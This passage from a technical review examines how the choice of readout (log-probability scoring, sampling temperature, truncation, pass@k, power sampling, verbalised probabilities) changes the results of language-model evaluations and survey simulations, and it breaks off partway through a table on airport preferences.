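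Under the standard procedure, the log-probability score is within two points of the generated score for six of the eight models. Gemma-4's 41-point gap disappears, so its low generated score was poor evidence that it lacked the knowledge. Even under the original procedure, the median gap across the eight models was only 2.8 points.

The saved replies suggest that a better extractor would not be enough to close Gemma-4's gap. Three extraction rules gave 2.1%, 45.6% and 45.7% on the same text. The strictest rule clearly missed answers, but the two looser ones gave nearly the same result, and both fell far short of 87%. On another test in the audit, many of Gemma-4's original replies contained no answer to extract, and some just repeated a number. Much of its gap on RedSage-Bench may likewise come from what it wrote under the original settings, though the audit did not change those settings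 one at a time.

Berriche and colleagues also measured how much each kind of change reordered the ten models in the audit. When they marked the original and new replies with the same regular expression, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.55 on RedSage-Bench. When they marked the new replies with both the regular expression and the language model, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.72. Changing how the models produced their replies therefore reordered the models more than changing how the replies were marked, both on RedSage-Bench and on four of the other seven benchmarks.

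Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS are the exceptions in the table. Their log-probability scores remain 28 and 58 points below their scores on written answers. Both models can write out reasoning before they answer, and letter probabilities taken before that reasoning may be a poor guide to their final answers, though the audit did not test this explanation. The audit does show that agreement between the two readouts can be misleading, because GPT-OSS at first scored about 26% under both, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

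The other six models' two scores agree closely on RedSage-Bench, but not on every test. On MMLU-CS, Gemma-4 scored 66% under log-probability scoring and 90% when it wrote its answers under the standard procedure, while Primus-Nemotron scored 87% and 76%, respectively. MMLU-CS has only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Gemma-4's 24-point gap is harder to attribute to chance.

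On MMLU-CS, Qwen3.6 at first scored 80% under log-probability scoring and 57% under generation, the reverse of its gap on the other benchmark. The standard procedure raised its generated score to 88%, which put generation ahead on both benchmarks. The apparent reversal therefore came largely from an initial generated score that was too low.

These comparisons omit GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the services the researchers used did not provide the necessary probabilities. The evidence on agreement is therefore most limited for leading commercial models.

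### When writing a reason makes a prediction worse

Every question in these tests has an answer that a model could know or work out. Retailers also use language models to predict what customers will do, and may ask for a written reason for each prediction. Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026), in *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, tested whether writing the reason first affects the prediction.

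The researchers used versions of Qwen3.5-27B, most of them trained further on shopping data, and compared the models' predictions with what real customers did. The tasks covered grocery coupons in Southeast Asia, online shopping vouchers, American grocery campaigns and customers' reactions when a shop stopped selling a product.

In the scored version, the model received a customer's history and an offer, along with an instruction to answer YES or NO. The researchers read the probabilities at the first token and calculated

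score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

In the generated version, the model first wrote two to four sentences of reasoning in the customer's voice. The researchers then gave the same YES/NO instruction and calculated the same score. Because both versions are scored from a probability, the comparison tests the effect of the written reasoning, not the effect of grading text.

They measured ranking accuracy with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen customer who acted scores higher than one who didn't. The scored version ranked customers better in 12 of 13 comparisons. The table shows its advantage in AUC points (hundredths) for the 11 comparisons where the paper lists both results from a Qwen model. A minus sign means that writing a reason improved the ranking.

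| Further training | Southeast Asian coupons | Online vouchers | American campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.2 | +2.5 | +3.9 |
| Mixed shopping questions, answer first | +1.5 | +8.4 | not tested |
| Invented customer profiles | +9.5 | +14.5 | not tested |
| The American campaign task, answer first | not tested | not tested | +3.0 |
| Shopping questions with reasons before answers | +13.7 | +12.5 | +9.3 |

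Another comparison used OpenAI's gpt-5.5, which doesn't provide token probabilities, so it generated a number instead. It did 1.4 points better when the number came before the reasons. In the task about discontinued products, the generated version predicted the same category for all 380 customers, so it couldn't rank them. The scored version of the same model reached an AUC of 0.766.

Kraisingkorn and colleagues report that the loss grows with training on the task. The table supports this only in part. Models trained to write reasons lost a great deal on all three tasks, and the only result that favoured writing a reason came from an untrained model. But the model trained directly on American campaigns lost slightly less than the untrained model.

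The researchers give a p-value of about 0.003 for 12 of 13 results being in the same direction. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but many share customers and nearly all use versions of the same base model, so the true uncertainty is larger. However, the separate 95% intervals for the American campaigns exclude zero.

Further tests suggest that the content of the model's reasoning causes the loss. Putting an empty or neutral reasoning block before the answer barely changed the AUC, which was about 0.745 with the block and 0.748 without it. Averaging over three written reasons recovered only 28% of the loss, so sampling noise doesn't explain most of it.

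The reasons often left out the most useful evidence, which in the Southeast Asian coupon task was how often the customer had redeemed coupons before. When the model trained to write reasons answered directly, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with this frequency, compared with only 0.31 when it wrote a reason first. Just 17% of its reasons mentioned the customer's record. Many used stock phrases about price instead, which made different customers look alike.

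After writing, the same model's probabilities also became much more extreme, with 87% below 0.02 or above 0.98. Extreme probabilities don't necessarily harm a ranking, because 0.002 is still higher than 0.001. In the American task, the untrained model gave extreme probabilities most often but had one of the smaller losses.

The ranking was better, but the probabilities were badly wrong. For the model trained on mixed shopping questions, the average scored probability in the Southeast Asian coupon task was 76%, but only 20% of customers used the coupon. The table adds a third readout, the verbalised probability, which is a number from 0 to 100 that the model stated before anything else. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

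| Readout | AUC | Brier score | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability read directly | 0.697 | 0.469 | 76% |
| Probability read after a written reason | 0.682 | 0.219 | 21% |
| Verbalised probability | 0.689 | 0.149 | 22% |

Giving every customer the same 20% chance would produce a Brier score of about 0.16, and only the verbalised probability does better. A shop deciding which customers should get a coupon needs a good ranking, while one estimating how many coupons customers will use needs accurate probabilities, so the two could reasonably choose different readouts. The verbalised probability isn't always a good compromise, however. The model trained on American campaigns already had accurate direct probabilities, and using the verbalised probability instead lowered its AUC by 4.6 points.

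All three researchers work for Amity Group, a company in this market, and also wrote the earlier paper on the retail model that part of this work builds on. This is a reason to want an independent replication. Two of the four datasets are public, as are the models used on them. The paper also reports that conventional statistical models did better than the language models wherever the researchers could fit one to the same data, a result that does little to promote their approach.

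Kraisingkorn and colleagues limit their conclusions to yes/no predictions about shoppers. There is good reason not to extend them to exams, because working through a mathematics problem can lead to the right answer, while a few sentences about a shopper can't settle whether that person will use a coupon and may draw attention away from the customer's record. For retailers who want both a ranking and an explanation, they recommend reading the probability first and asking for the explanation afterwards. The explanation then can't change the ranking, though it may not describe what produced the score.

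## Does temperature change what a model can do, or only what it shows?

Changing the temperature does not change a model's logits. Without truncation, the same set of replies is possible at every temperature above zero. But an evaluator sees only a limited number of replies, and the temperature affects which ones are likely to appear. Comparing two models at a single temperature can therefore rank them in the wrong order, because one may simply have sharper probabilities.

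### Text generators that seemed better than language models

In 2017 and 2018, several research groups reported that generative adversarial networks (GANs), then a new kind of text generator, did better than ordinary language models. An ordinary model learns by predicting the next token of human text, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A GAN avoids it by training two networks against each other. A generator writes text, a discriminator learns to distinguish that text from human writing, and the generator learns from the discriminator's output.

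One common test used an artificial language. Researchers gave a small network random parameters and used it to produce the training text. They could calculate the exact probability of any text under this network, so they could score any generator by how improbable its output was, with lower scores being better.

| Generator | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, temperature 1 | 9.40 |
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
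| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| IRL | 6.91 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Ordinary model, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) added the two low-temperature results. The ordinary model does worse than all four GANs at temperature 1 but does better than all of them at 0.4.

A model at a temperature near zero gets the best score in the table, but it is the least useful generator because it writes the same sequence over and over. Caccia and colleagues therefore measured diversity as well as quality. They generated text from each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gave each model a curve. A model is the better generator if its quality is higher at every level of diversity, but if the curves cross, the choice depends on how much diversity the user wants. Testing each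 model at only one temperature doesn't show whether the curves cross.

They also tested the models on news sentences. They measured quality with BLEU-5, which checks for overlap with human text in sequences of up to five words. Self-BLEU compares the generated sentences with each other, so a lower value means more variety. LeakGAN scored 0.27 for quality and 0.51 on Self-BLEU, while the ordinary model at temperature 0.8 scored 0.32 and 0.41, which is better on both. Across the range of temperatures, the ordinary model did better than every GAN on the news text, but one related method matched it on the artificial language.

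Caccia and colleagues suggest that the GANs had looked better because earlier comparisons had counted a loss of variety as an improvement in quality. The variety of a GAN's output fell sharply as soon as adversarial training began, much as it would have at a lower temperature.

Better tuning doesn't explain the ordinary model's win, since the researchers tried 300 configurations of their own GAN and only 50 of the ordinary model. The quality measure, BLEU-5, is less convincing. Real news text scored only 0.23, below both LeakGAN and the ordinary model, so a high score doesn't show that the text is good. The researchers acknowledge this, and they got the same result when they scored the text with a separate language model.

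A partial reply came a year later. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, built a GAN called ScratchGAN that, unlike earlier ones, didn't start out as an ordinary language model. They also compared models across temperatures, but the measures disagreed:

- Fréchet distance converts sentences to numbers that represent their meaning, then compares the overall distribution of generated and human sentences. ScratchGAN did slightly better.
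- Scores from separate language models suggested that the ordinary model's text was more diverse.
- Perplexity on unseen news text was 154 for ScratchGAN and 42 for the ordinary model, where lower is better. This test favours the ordinary model, which learned by minimising perplexity.

None of these measures is reliable alone. A simple statistical model of five-word sequences scored 20.67 out of 100 on BLEU-5, almost as high as real text (20.73), even though its writing was very poor. Fréchet distance is sensitive to sentence length. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues describe their GAN as comparable to an ordinary model, which weakens the claim that GANs are worse on every measure but doesn't support the original claim that they are better.

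### Equal tuning for min-p sampling

A similar dispute arose over a sampling method. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p sampling, which removes every token whose probability falls below a set fraction of the most probable token's:

threshold = p_base × p_max

"Turning Up the Heat", the paper that introduced min-p sampling, gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that ends "refraction, reflection, and dispersion of". At temperature 1, the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3, this falls to 34.4%, with 8.1% for "sunlight" and 3.4% for "water". Min-p sampling removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction, p_base, of the top token's. If p_base is 0.1, the threshold here is 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain, and rescaling raises "light" to 80.9%. Top-p sampling keeps many more tokens and leaves "light"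 at 38.2%. Where no token is very probable, as at the start of a story, the min-p threshold falls and more tokens remain.

The paper reports these scores for Mistral 7B on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1% | 35.2% |
| 1.0 | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.7% | 18.4% |
| 2.0 | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Nguyen and colleagues concluded that min-p was better than top-p, especially at high temperatures. On mathematics problems, min-p scored far higher than top-p at temperature 1.5, but the highest scores were at 0.7, where the two methods did about the same, so someone who can choose the temperature has no reason to use 1.5. The results on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, have a similar weakness. At temperature 3, min-p kept the answers readable and scored 24.6%, compared with 0.5% for top-p, but guessing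 would score 25%.

Nguyen and colleagues defend fixed temperatures by arguing that users commonly choose one and keep it. They also tried 20 combinations of settings for each method on GSM8K and found that min-p offered better combinations of accuracy and diversity.

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) compared sampling methods given the same amount of tuning. They ran GSM8K on nine models, in base and instruction-tuned versions, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. For top-k, top-p and min-p, they also tried six truncation values each. They picked N settings per method at random, recorded the best score, and repeated this 150 times for each N up to 100. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods. Nguyen's group objected that the prompt format suited only Llama models. In a rerun with the standard format, min-p beat the other methods for two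 of 12 models.

Equal tuning matters because a method tried at more settings has more chances to score well by luck. If two methods are equally good and chance moves each setting's score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten settings for one method will be about 1.5 points higher, on average, than a single setting for the other. For creative writing, the original paper tested about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for plain sampling. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, it also reported the higher of two scores for min-p (52.01, not 50.14) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07, not 50.43). A later version gives 50.43 for top-p.

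The human ratings were no stronger as evidence for min-p. The first version of the min-p paper left out a third of the scores, which were those for plain sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues made 12 comparisons of min-p with plain and top-p sampling, covering quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of them before correcting for the number of tests, and in one after correcting. That comparison was with plain sampling on quality at temperature 3, where people rated min-p 7.57 out of 10 and plain sampling 6.83. At temperature 1, the ratings were 8.02 and 7.96, so min-p's clearest advantage came at a temperature where both methods were rated lower.

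Schaeffer and colleagues' large experiment measured accuracy on one benchmark, so it doesn't test the claim about combining accuracy with diversity. They say more research is needed before concluding that all sampling methods perform alike after equal tuning. Even with these limits, the evidence supports the conclusion that min-p can keep text usable at temperatures where other methods fail, but there is little sign that it improves a model's answers when the user can choose the temperature.

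### Several attempts and the best temperature

Both disputes concern the quality of a typical output. An evaluator might instead give a model several attempts at a problem to find out whether it can solve it at all. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues used it in 2021 to evaluate models that write programs, and other researchers have since applied it to mathematics.

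To estimate pass@k for one problem, an evaluator draws n answers, where n is at least k, counts the c correct ones, and uses the formula that Reisizadeh and colleagues applied to leaks after unlearning:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

With ten answers, two of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

The estimator above is unbiased, meaning that its average equals the true value. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which uses c/n as the success rate, gives results that are too low on average. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so its true pass@2 is 75%. If the evaluator draws two answers, there is a 25% chance that neither is correct, a 50% chance that one is and a 25% chance that both are. In these three cases, the simpler formula gives 0%, 75% and 100%, for an average of 62.5% weighted by probability. The estimator above gives 0%, 100% and 100%, for a weighted average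 of 75%.

The best temperature tends to rise with k. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 on half the problems and 0.1 on the other half, and in each case gives the remaining probability to a single wrong answer.

| Temperature | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 56% |
| 1 | 40% | 83% |

With one attempt, a low temperature is best because it makes the model reliable on problems where its most likely answer is right. With ten attempts, the model will almost certainly solve those problems even at a higher temperature. The extra attempts help only on the other problems, where a low temperature makes the right answer rarer. For real models, raising the temperature eventually stops helping because the text breaks down, as it did for Mistral 7B on GSM8K.

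Changing k, the number of samples drawn per problem, can also reverse the ranking of two models at the same temperature. Suppose a tuned model solves half the problems with probability 0.9 per sample and never solves the rest, while its base model solves every problem with probability 0.2 per sample. With one sample per problem, the tuned model solves 45% of the problems on average and the base model solves 20%. With ten independent samples, the tuned model solves about 50% and the base model about 89%.

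| Attempts (k) | Tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 49% |
| 4 | 50% | 59% |
| 10 | 50% | 89% |

The tuned model is much better for a user who asks once, but the base model is better for a user who asks four or more times and can recognise a correct answer, for example by running tests on a program.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

This reversal is central to a dispute about reasoning models. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions, a program grades them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. One view is that this teaches models new ways of reasoning, and another is that it makes them use reasoning they could already produce more often.

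Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared how models performed on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they tested base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95.

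The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, increased, usually into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Two models trained for competition mathematics were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models with one attempt on AIME24, a set of 30 problems, but they also fell behind as k increased.

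The same trade-off appeared during training. In one experiment, accuracy on the training problems with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On Minerva, training increased both the number of problems that the model nearly always solved and the number that it never solved. On AIME24, the base model also solved almost all the problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models more efficient without giving them new reasoning ability. By contrast, distillation, which here meant training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, raised the small model's whole pass@k curve.

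A model with hundreds of attempts might guess a number correctly. To check for this, the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved, those with success rates below 5%. At least one solution had correct reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME24, they found correct reasoning in five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. These numbers are small, but the programming results support them, since a lucky guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests.

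Alternatively, the trained models may only look narrower because their probabilities are sharper. If a model gives a correct solution a probability of 0.001 and one wrong solution the remaining 0.999, ten attempts will find the correct one about 1% of the time. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the correct solution's probability to about 0.03, and ten attempts will then find it 27% of the time. Yue and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so sharper probabilities explain only part of the difference.

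Truncation may also explain why some solutions go missing after reinforcement learning. With top-p at 0.95, a model that gives one token a probability of 0.96 can't choose any other token at that step. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability, so top-p may remove more options from a trained model than from its base model. A higher temperature lets more tokens through, but top-p can still exclude some. Sampling both models without truncation would show how many of the missing solutions truncation had removed.

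A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If it fails 256 times in a row, its chance of success per attempt is probably below about 1.2%, but it need not be zero. However, a model that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts is of little use to someone who can only ask a few times. Yue and colleagues accept that even random tokens would spell out a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether a model can solve a problem therefore depends on how many attempts one considers reasonable.

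The results at k = 1 also need care, particularly on small tests. If a model solved each of AIME24's 30 problems with probability 0.5, two runs that differed only in their random draws would score about ten points apart on average. Averaging 64 answers per problem would reduce the standard error on these problems from about nine points to about one. A 30-point lead is too large to come from this randomness, but a five-point lead from single runs would be poor evidence that a training method works.

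Part of the trained models' advantage with one attempt may also come from better formatting. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples and found that they often wrote unformatted or nonsensical replies. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the developers' report on a recent base model, uses pass@k with many samples because base models often make formatting errors and their results vary greatly from one sample to the next. It avoids worked examples on harder problems because these can restrict how long the model reasons. If training mainly taught a model to finish its answer properly, its pass@1 would rise even if its mathematics hadn't improved.

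The dispute was still open in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position to Yue and colleagues, at least for training on a planned sequence of problems, or curriculum. Both could be right if the result depends on the training method. Yue and colleagues blame current methods rather than reinforcement learning in general, and they leave open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model. In their own experiments, sampling 32 solutions per problem during training instead of eight raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still did better in the end.

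### Better answers without any training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, suggested that if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model's probabilities, a better sampling method might achieve the same result without further training.

Their method, power sampling, sharpens the probability of the complete reply by raising it to a power α. They used this instead of lowering the temperature, which sharpens each token's probabilities separately. A small example, adapted from theirs, shows the difference. Suppose the first token can be A or B. A leads to a single reply with probability 0.40, and B leads to three different replies with probability 0.20 each.

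| Sampling method | Chance of the reply starting with A |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% |
| Temperature 0.5, token by token | 31% |
| Power sampling with α = 2 | 57% |

At temperature 0.5, the model squares the probabilities of the first tokens, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, which favours B more. Power sampling instead squares the probabilities of the four complete replies, giving 0.16 for the reply that starts with A and 0.04 for each of the others. The reply that starts with A is the most probable of the four, and it becomes rarer at the lower temperature but more common under power sampling. Karan and Du argue that power sampling helps with reasoning for this reason, since an early step can look promising but lead only to poor continuations.

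Caccia and colleagues had pointed out the same difference in 2018 but found sharpening whole sentences too slow for their purposes. Calculating it exactly would require the probability of every possible reply. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from distributions that are too large to list:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
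2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the probabilities of the old and new versions and decides which to keep.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model adds the next block.

If the model writes its new versions at temperature 1, the program accepts one with probability

min(1, (P(new) / P(old))^(α − 1))

The program has no access to the right answer. With α = 4, the value the researchers used, it always accepts a more probable version and accepts one that is half as probable one time in eight. Accepting some less probable versions keeps it from simply searching for the most probable reply. In the researchers' experiments, the model wrote the new versions at a lower temperature, which adds a correction to the formula.

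The researchers compared this with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, which they trained on mathematics problems. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
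| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Reinforcement learning appears to add 28.9 points on MATH500. Sampling the base model at low temperature recovers 19.4 of them, about two thirds, and power sampling recovers 25.2. For the more general Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature recovers just over half of the gain and power sampling 86%. Anyone who compares a trained model with its base model under ordinary sampling will therefore credit training with a large improvement that a different sampling method could have produced.

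Reinforcement learning still did best on mathematics, the subject used for training. Its small differences from power sampling on the other two tests could be chance, since HumanEval has 164 problems and the GPQA set 198. The largest difference in the paper, on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, is also misleading. Power sampling scored 73.2% and the reinforcement-learned version scored 13.4%, but the training had lowered the model's score from 21.3%, so most of the difference reflects how badly the training turned out for programming.

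Power sampling also kept the variety that reinforcement learning lost. On MATH500, it beat the model trained with reinforcement learning at every k above 1 and matched the base model at high k. Together with Yue and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that much of what these models seemed to gain from reinforcement learning was already in the base models' probabilities. The evidence comes from fairly small models, though, and is weaker for models that have had far more of this training.

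Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. With the same number of tokens, a user could draw nearly nine ordinary answers, but would then need a way to choose among them, which power sampling doesn't require. Later work has tried to refine the technique. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), for example, proposes a version guided by entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token.

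### Answers that sampling doesn't reach

No sampling method reliably reveals everything that a model's probabilities contain. Suppose the right answer to a question has a probability of one in 100,000 and a particular wrong answer has a probability of one in a million. In 1,000 samples, the right answer has only about a 1% chance of appearing at all. The model would almost never write either answer, but log-probability scoring would still rank the right one higher because it is ten times as probable.

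Raising the temperature would make the right answer more common, but it would do the same for many other improbable replies. Power sampling would make the right answer even rarer, since it favours replies that are already probable. An evaluator can measure the answer's probability directly, as Hayes and colleagues did with memorised passages. This requires already knowing the answer, so it doesn't help a user who is trying to find it.

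## Which readout speaks for a model's opinions and preferences?

When two readouts disagree about the capital of Australia, an evaluator can look up the answer. A question such as "Do you support a higher tax on petrol?" has no answer key. If greedy decoding, sampling and log-probability scoring give three different results, the evaluator can't find the best readout by checking which one is right. It depends on what the number should measure. Researchers who give questionnaires to models have wanted to know three different things:

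- what the model would say to a user who asked the question
- how the model would describe a population, such as American voters
- whether the model has a stable preference, one that persists when the wording, the format or the setting changes

An evaluator can check what a model would say by collecting replies under the conditions users face, and can check the model's description of a population against a real survey. A stable preference is hardest to check because there is no outside record of it. The evaluator can only test whether different measurements agree with each other and with what the model does.

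### One hundred simulated respondents

Suppose a model answers "support" to the petrol question with probability 0.55 and "oppose" with probability 0.45. A researcher asks it 100 times and treats each reply as if it came from a different survey respondent.

| Readout | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100 | 0 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | about 60 | about 40 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | about 55 | about 45 |
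| Sampling, temperature 2 | about 53 | about 47 |

The same probabilities can therefore produce a unanimous public or a divided one. If 55% of real people support the tax, sampling at temperature 1 describes them well. A common measure of the error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the predicted shares p and the real shares q:

TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

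This measure is 0 when the shares match and 1 when they do not overlap. Here it is about 0 at temperature 1, 0.05 at temperature 0.5 and 0.45 under greedy decoding. But if a company runs the model with greedy decoding, every user who asks this question will read "support", so the unanimous result correctly describes that company's product.

None of the rows shows whether the model has a stable preference. The 0.55 could come from a mild leaning, from opinion polls in the training text, or from a tendency to choose the first option. If the probability of "support" falls to 0.45 when "oppose" comes first, the model favours whichever option comes first, not the tax.

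Researchers who simulate surveys usually describe a different person, called a persona, in each prompt. Suppose the model gives "support" a probability of 0.9 for 50 of the personas and 0.2 for the other 50. The average is still 0.55, but greedy decoding now produces 50 supporters instead of 100, and temperature 0.5 produces about 52. Greedy decoding preserves the difference between the two groups of personas, so the choice of decoding method matters less.

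### Opinions read from option probabilities

Early studies often read opinions from the first token's probabilities. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) lists *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) as an example. The 2023 study compared models' opinions with those of American demographic groups. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found a substantial mismatch, which persisted even when a model was steered towards a particular group. The unsteered answers are evidence of what a model says by default, but steering it towards a group tests how it describes that group.

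Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the same kind of readout in 2023 and questioned whether it measured opinions. They found that much of the signal was a bias towards certain letters, which vanished when they shuffled the options. If a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.7 whatever A stands for, it will appear to support the petrol tax by 70% to 30% when "support" is option A, and to oppose it by the same margin when the options are swapped. Averaging over both orders gives 50%, but this isn't evidence of a balanced opinion, because the model may have ignored the content of the options.

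Röttger and colleagues (2024) objected to forcing models to choose, after finding that models' answers to a political test changed when they could reply freely. Ahnert and colleagues add that, in the same study, instructions such as "take a clear stance" also changed which option a model chose. A forced choice is therefore weak evidence of what a model would tell users, especially if the model would otherwise refuse, as the smallest Llama 2 chat model often did on survey questions. It could still be evidence of a leaning, but only if different ways of forcing the choice gave the same answer.

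### Eight ways to simulate a survey

Meister and colleagues compared three ways of simulating the opinions of whole groups: token probabilities, repeated samples and verbalised distributions, in which the model writes a probability for every option. Ahnert and colleagues report that verbalised distributions worked best in this comparison.

Ahnert and colleagues simulated individual people instead, and compared eight methods using 32 million simulated responses. They tested Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They count ten models, but two of these are Qwen models tested both with and without reasoning. The prompts told the model that it was a political scientist predicting an answer, then described a real survey participant by details such as age, religion and party. The model had to predict one of the following:

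- how 4,270 Americans voted in 2016, with three options
- how 1,976 Germans voted in 2017, with nine options
- how 6,771 Germans voted in 2025, with ten options
- how 500 Americans answered seven questions about social and cultural change on a five-point scale

The researchers scored the predictions for individuals with macro F1, which gives rarely chosen options the same weight as common ones. For groups, such as women or the residents of one state, they averaged the individual predictions and compared the result with the real answers. They also presented the options in four versions, with or without index letters and in the original or reversed order. They measured agreement between versions with Fleiss's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

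The table shows the results across all four surveys. The columns for people and groups give the improvement over first-token probabilities, in standard deviations, and κ is for the models with at least 32 billion parameters.

| Method | What the researcher records | People | Groups | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Option probabilities at the first token | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| First-token restricted | The same, with all other tokens blocked | +0.75 | −0.03 | 0.53 |
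| Answer prefix | Option probabilities after "My answer is" | +0.42 | +0.67 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | One valid option in a fixed format | +1.54 | +0.85 | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | Reasoning, then one valid option | +1.58 | +1.09 | 0.69 |
| Verbalised distribution | A stated probability for every option | +1.44 | +1.43 | 0.60 |
| Open reply, classified | One option that the model picks to match its own free reply | +1.44 | +0.88 | 0.76 |
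| Open reply, distribution | Probabilities that the model assigns to its own free reply | +1.27 | +1.10 | 0.69 |

Ahnert and colleagues conclude that the three restricted generation methods (restricted choice, restricted reasoning and verbalised distribution) work best overall, and they advise against using token probabilities. The restricted methods outperformed token probabilities by a large margin and open replies by a much smaller one. Classified open replies gave the most consistent results across versions of the answer options, but they took orders of magnitude more computing time than restricted choice. Reasoning models did not consistently do better with their reasoning switched on.

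The token-probability methods did poorly partly because they produced more invalid responses, especially with reasoning models, and the researchers counted these as wrong when they scored individuals. The prompt for these methods also put them at a disadvantage for groups, because it told the model to reply with only the most probable option, while the verbalised method asked for the probability of each. A model that followed the first instruction perfectly would put nearly all its probability on one option, even if it had an accurate idea of how the group votes.

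Predicting individuals well and describing groups well can also require different answers. Suppose 70 of 100 people with the same description voted for one candidate. Predicting that candidate for everyone is right 70% of the time, and no other prediction does better without more information. But it puts the group's support for that candidate at 100% instead of 70%. Something like this may have happened with the American election. Restricted choice raised macro F1 by 0.148 over first-token probabilities, but its estimates for groups were no better. Their total variation distance was 0.045 higher, which was not a statistically significant difference.

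On that survey, no method described groups significantly better than first-token probabilities did, and three did significantly worse. The large improvements were on the German elections, where verbalised distributions reduced the distance by 0.219 for 2017 and 0.296 for 2025. Verbalised distributions had the lowest distance on three of the four surveys, and open replies turned into distributions did slightly better on the fourth. The advice against token probabilities is therefore well supported for German elections with nine or ten options, but has much less support for an American election with three.

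The survey on social change partly repeats Santurkar and colleagues' work. On this survey, the choice of method mattered little at the individual level. The other methods changed macro F1 by between −0.032 and +0.052 compared with first-token probabilities. This is some reassurance about using first-token probabilities, but a few questions and 500 people are too little data to confirm or overturn the original study's conclusions.

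Even a perfect simulation would not match every individual. In the American data, one strong Democrat in California reported voting for Trump, which no one would predict from the description. Survey answers also contain errors, as Ahnert and colleagues acknowledge. Still, researchers can check a simulation against real answers, which they can't do when they ask for a model's own view. Because the model's task was to predict other people's answers, a good score shows that a method is suitable for describing a population, but not that it would reveal what the model itself prefers.

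### One airport or thirty-five

Huang and colleagues studied what they call preference distributions, mainly by asking models where a traveller would fly from a given airport, with a list of 300 American airports to choose from. They had no real answers to compare the models' answers with. They mainly used the verbalised distribution. To justify this method, they compared it with asking for a single destination 300 times, in a pilot study with Llama-3.3-70B and a traveller leaving Indianapolis.

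| Method | Temperature | Different destinations | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 single choices | 0.2 | 1 | 0 bits |
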